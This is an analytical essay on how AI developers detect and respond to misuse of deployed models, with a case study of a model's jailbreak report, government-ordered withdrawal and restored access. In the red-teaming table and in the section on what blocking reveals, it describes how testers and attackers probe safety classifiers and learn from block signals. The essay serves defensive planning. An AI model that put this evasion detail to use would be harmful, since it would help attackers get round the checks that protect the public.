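In this plan, one officer can suspend the model but both must agree to bring it back, because bringing it back by mistake could do irreversible harm, while a mistaken suspension would only interrupt its benefits for a few days. If nobody decides by the deadline, the next stricter response should take effect automatically. The whole process must also fit within the response deadline from the uplift model, which was 21 or 52 days in the earlier example.

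A single alarm isn't proof of an attack. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1% chance that a fourfold rise in misuse is under way. After the alarm at 7 sounds, the probability is 60%. If the chance beforehand was only 0.1%, it is 13%. With a benefit of 1 a day and harm of 5, the developer should restrict access during its investigation if the probability is above 20%, as it is in the first case but not the second. If the harm could be a hundred times as large, it should restrict access in both.

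The developer can restrict access by limiting the model to vetted customers, lowering the number of queries allowed per account, or stopping the model from using tools such as a web browser. Some customers will depend on the system, so the developer should tell them in advance that their access might be restricted and offer an older model as a substitute. If the model's weights are open, the developer can do none of this and can only warn potential victims and help them defend themselves.

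Published company policies are often vaguer than this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A template by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, at least includes sections on preparing for serious incidents and on what should trigger a policy review.

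Developers should set the conditions for restoring access as carefully as the triggers for restricting it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, its new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts at the jailbreak that had prompted the export controls. That is a useful minimum condition, but it covers only the reported technique, so a developer should also require the tests in the table. It should also limit how many attempts an account can make, since an attacker who keeps retrying may still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of them.

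### What blocking reveals to attackers

Attackers learn something from every block they can see. The only feedback the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack needed was whether each input had been blocked. An attacker whose account is banned immediately after a suspicious request knows which request to change. Banning several hundred accounts together a week later reveals much less, but it gives their owners another week to use the model. A reasonable compromise is to block dangerous answers immediately and delay the bans, unless a user is close to causing serious harm.

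A developer could also hide the block by quietly giving a suspicious user worse answers. This makes it harder for an attacker to experiment, but affected honest users can't tell that anything is wrong, so they can't complain. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the system switched him to an older model. Because the switch was visible, he could criticise it publicly, and such complaints help the developer find false positives.

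Anthropic also uses a "safety margin", so its classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An attacker who finds requests that narrowly avoid being blocked may therefore still get nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false positives. A developer can also widen the margin for a few days while it fixes a weakness, which is less disruptive than suspending the model.

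### The privacy cost of monitoring

Auditors read users' conversations, which may contain medical details or trade secrets. The developer can protect users by removing names, limiting who can read the conversations, and deleting them soon afterwards. But deletion also destroys evidence. If the developer keeps conversations for 14 days and takes 30 days to notice a jailbreak, it can't find out who used the jailbreak in the first 16 days or what they obtained.

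Some business customers don't want the developer to keep their data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for them that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Automated monitoring can catch misuse that its classifiers recognise, but if no text is kept, nobody can later search old sessions for a technique the classifiers missed. The developer can partly compensate by vetting these customers more carefully, planting test sessions in its own accounts, and asking customers to keep records that they could search after an incident.

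A developer could keep a small random sample of ordinary users' sessions for at least as long as it usually takes to detect misuse, and delete the rest sooner. Keeping only the sessions that classifiers flag would protect more people's privacy, but the developer would be unable to measure what the classifiers miss.

### Reporting duties

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. Under the accompanying code of practice, the first report is due 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm. The limit is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. California's law on frontier AI allows 15 days for a critical safety incident and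 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

These duties mostly concern harm that has happened or is imminent. They probably don't cover a universal jailbreak that a researcher reports privately and that nobody has used to hurt anyone. Regulators may therefore hear nothing about a weakness at the time when a warning would be most useful.

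Article 72 of the AI Act also requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to monitor them after release, as Singh notes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, NIST's risk management framework calls for monitoring, incident response and plans for taking a system out of service, but following it is voluntary.

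The shortest reporting deadlines are a day or two, so a developer that waits to finish its investigation before contacting the authorities could easily miss one. The response table should therefore name the person who files the reports, and staff should record when they first learned of each incident.

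## The release, withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By that Friday night nobody outside the company could use it, and it became available again on 1 July. This is a good case for trying out the procedure above because Anthropic published its launch tests, a forecast of how long its safeguards would last, and an account of the repair.

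Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the public. Only the safeguards therefore kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. In one test in Anthropic's system card, the model without safeguards wrote a working exploit for flaws in Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's most capable public model until then. The gap gives a rough idea of what attackers stood to gain from a universal jailbreak.

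### The evidence on launch day

Anthropic didn't claim that its cyber safeguards were unbreakable. It expected them to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It had this evidence:

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
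| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | One exploit for Firefox, plus some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

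The 1,000 hours are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants in the public bounty attacked a different model with similar but not identical safeguards, and they couldn't run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Even without these limitations, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would be consistent with a rate of about one every 330 hours, by the calculation for tests that find nothing.

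The institute's test was much shorter but closer to a real attack, because its team kept adapting to the safeguards that Anthropic was about to launch. The team couldn't yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, but it was working on changes that might. The institute warned against using the time it took to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, since the team had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the same safeguards, and none worked. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks.

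A forecaster on 9 June should therefore have given more weight to the institute's few days than to the bounty's 1,000 hours. It looked quite possible that skilled effort would produce a universal jailbreak within a few weeks.

That wasn't necessarily a reason to hold the model back, because Anthropic hosted it and had prepared to repair its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

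### The fallback and the safety margin

Fable 5's cyber safeguards used a probe to monitor the model's internal activity in every conversation. The probe passed anything suspicious to a second model, which helped determine whether to block it. When a request was blocked, Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on most interfaces. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the same fallback for certain requests about biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers.

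A fallback is better for honest users than a refusal because they still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. It also makes harm easier to estimate. If the classifiers catch an attacker, the attacker gets answers only from Opus 4.8, which was already public, so the release adds no uplift. Anthropic concluded on these grounds that Fable 5 gave no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8.

The switch isn't always immediate, though. In one set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Some of those turns were probably harmless preparation, but an attacker might still get useful work out of the stronger model before the switch.

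The classifiers also had the wide safety margin mentioned earlier, so they blocked many harmless requests. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what they were meant to block:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, simulated break-ins | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
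| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

The margin covers much of the third row and a little of the fourth. A minor jailbreak usually unlocks only requests in the margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single dangerous behaviour.

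Fable 5's classifiers disrupted security workers most. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* quotes an IBM researcher who said Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". This is compatible with SecurityWeek's report that at least 95% of early sessions ran without any fallback. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could have interrupted every one of them and still left 95% of all sessions unaffected.

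The margin also had a less obvious drawback. When someone gets an answer that the classifiers normally block, it looks like a breach even if the answer is harmless. A wider margin produces more of these harmless cases, and an outsider can't easily tell them from dangerous ones. This contributed a lot to what happened next.

### From launch to shutdown

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round Fable 5's restrictions and posted screenshots on X. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that persuading the model to keep talking after it refuses is different from defeating the separate classifiers.

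Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, made the claim that mattered. On Thursday 11 June, it gave US officials a report in which its researchers described a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

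On Friday, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person could have access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m., roughly three and a half days after its public release.

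The order also covered Mythos 5, so the vetted defenders for whom this less restricted model was meant lost access to it. The government let some US organisations regain access on 26 June.

### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws. After more testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

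If those tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new, and Anthropic's draft severity scale would probably rate such a jailbreak as merely informational. But the tests covered only the flaws in the report, so they don't show what the method could have done with harder targets that only a Mythos-class model can exploit. To find out, someone would have to try the method on such targets and report how often it worked. Anthropic says the method exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it hasn't published such results.

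Anthropic described Amazon's finding as a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but the finding included exploit code, and Anthropic's own list puts writing exploits in the high-risk group that Fable 5 was supposed to block. Anthropic may well be right, since code that demonstrates a flaw can be a legitimate way to check a repair, but an official reading the report could reasonably have disagreed.

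The government's reasons are known mostly from interviews and social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after he refused. Sacks also said it was inconsistent for Anthropic to lobby for treating Mythos as a cyberweapon and then describe a way around the guardrails as minor.

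Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior White House official, quoted by IAPP, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say that officials gave it no details to work with. Perhaps both sides are describing the same calls, since a company that argues about whether a problem is serious can easily sound as if it is refusing to fix it.

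Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and hadn't bypassed anything. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, which makes her account valuable, but Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

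Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group, which argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories also said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Firefox results, where the model wrote ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8. Their case is much stronger for Fable 5 with its safeguards working than for the underlying model.

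Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export limits on AI models may be justified, criticised the process. He wanted clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision.

### Whether a shutdown made sense

The best argument for the order is that officials couldn't know on Friday afternoon how extensive the weakness was. In the earlier example, the chance of a real breach had to be above 20% to justify restricting access during an investigation. If the harm could be a hundred times as large, a chance above 0.2% is enough. Officials who believed that attackers might soon have Mythos's full abilities could justify a pause with little evidence.

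But this is an argument for a short pause, because each day of testing that finds nothing worse makes a serious breach less likely. The controls lasted 18 days. Pausing only the risky uses, for example by sending all security and coding work to Opus 4.8 for a few days, would also have been less disruptive. Nothing public shows whether either side proposed this.

Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Its own bounty gives that claim some support, since participants found two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. If outsiders spent 10,000 hours a month attacking a popular model with the same success, they would find 20 a month. A three-day pause for each would add up to 60 days in a 30-day month. A workable rule therefore has to consider what a jailbreak lets people do, and on 12 June Anthropic and the government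 had no agreed way to judge that.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which the Commerce Secretary said that exporting the models no longer required a licence.

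The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but even a small increase could affect many people. Suppose users run a million coding sessions a day and the classifier wrongly interrupts an extra 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If 20 people a day would otherwise have used the reported method, that is 250 extra harmless sessions interrupted for each of those people.

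The repair prevents very little of the harm in Amazon's report, because the blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. The repair may still have been worthwhile, since it might have blocked a way to cause worse harm and it helped to end the controls. But a developer that judged repairs only by the harm they prevent would probably have given this one a low priority.

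It isn't clear how long the repair took, because Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready. Anthropic had earlier estimated that adjusting a classifier would take 1 to 10 days. The 19 days between Amazon's call and the end of the controls also included negotiations and government testing.

Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported that a researcher on X claimed to have jailbroken the model again two days after its return. The outlet described the story as online rumour, and there seems to be no public confirmation from Anthropic or an independent tester, so the claim is weak evidence that the new safeguards failed.

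Anthropic then loosened some of the restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 7 August, reports a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new boundary is in the right place, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. In early September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, continuing its policy of releasing one model in two forms.

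### Which forecasts held

It's hard to say whether the safeguards survived the forecast "several days" of expert attack, because Anthropic didn't define in advance what would count as a break. If answers to single questions count, the forecast failed before launch, when the institute got such answers within hours. If only a universal jailbreak counts, the forecast held, since Anthropic said on 30 June, three weeks after launch, that nobody had discovered one. But the public had the model for only about three and a half days of that time, hardly longer than the forecast period.

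Anthropic also predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks and eventually universal ones. People did find narrow jailbreaks, which was easy to predict. The prediction about universal jailbreaks can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline.

Anthropic's forecast about false positives was less accurate at first. At launch, it expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline as it refined the safeguards, but the new classifier increased fallbacks on harmless coding requests three weeks later. Fallbacks on harmless biology requests fell sharply in August.

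Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's block rate of over 99% is evidence against the first prediction, at least for the specific method, but the extra false positives in coding and debugging support the second.

### The response nobody had planned for

Anthropic prepared for attackers. It expected people to try to bypass its safeguards for money, paid others to try first, and said how it would respond to a public universal jailbreak. But a business partner's report of a narrow jailbreak, followed by a government order, shut the model down.

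Government involvement wasn't a complete surprise. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times, and a source close to the company says the officials didn't object. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security a week earlier, and Fox Business reports that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case. But Anthropic and the government evidently hadn't agreed on what kind of finding would justify a withdrawal, who would check it, or how quickly. Anthropic later wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

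In the terms used earlier, Anthropic's release was a game with at least three sides. Attackers look for weaknesses, while a government responds to what others tell it about those weaknesses. The government may act on a report that would not help an attacker, so a developer can have excellent safeguards against misuse and still have its model withdrawn for weeks.

A developer can roughly estimate whether a delay to reduce this risk is worthwhile. Suppose another week of talks before launch would have settled the rules and prevented an 18-day shutdown. Counting only lost days of use, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown is above 7/18, or 39%. Few people would have put it that high on 8 June. But talks during the weeks of testing could have settled the rules with almost no delay, and a shutdown also does lasting damage to customers' trust.

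Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so an order restricting only some of them led it to shut off access for everyone. A response plan should therefore cover restrictions that others might impose, and the developer should check that it can apply them without a full shutdown.

Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. These steps should make a repeat of the events of 12 June less likely, but they may also make developers more cautious about disagreeing with officials. One person familiar with the order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

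### Gaps in the public record

Amazon's report isn't public, so outsiders rely on Anthropic, Moussouris and anonymous officials for what it contained, and their accounts conflict on basic points. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one narrow, potential jailbreak. The other companies may have found something worse, or they may only have called to say they were worried.

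The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the Commerce Department most likely used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately, by letter, to get a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips going to China, but never so broadly. Tom's Hardware cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which may have been another motive. Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If that suspicion was a motive, better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

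Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone misused Fable 5 in its first days. Anthropic found no sign that users had got past its safeguards to obtain dangerous content, and under its 30-day retention rule it should still have had the launch-week records when the model returned. But only Anthropic could search those records, and a search can miss an attack the company doesn't know how to recognise.

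Nobody outside the talks knows what ended the controls. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less than the promises Anthropic made alongside it. A developer in the same position couldn't tell from this case whether to work first on engineering or on negotiation.
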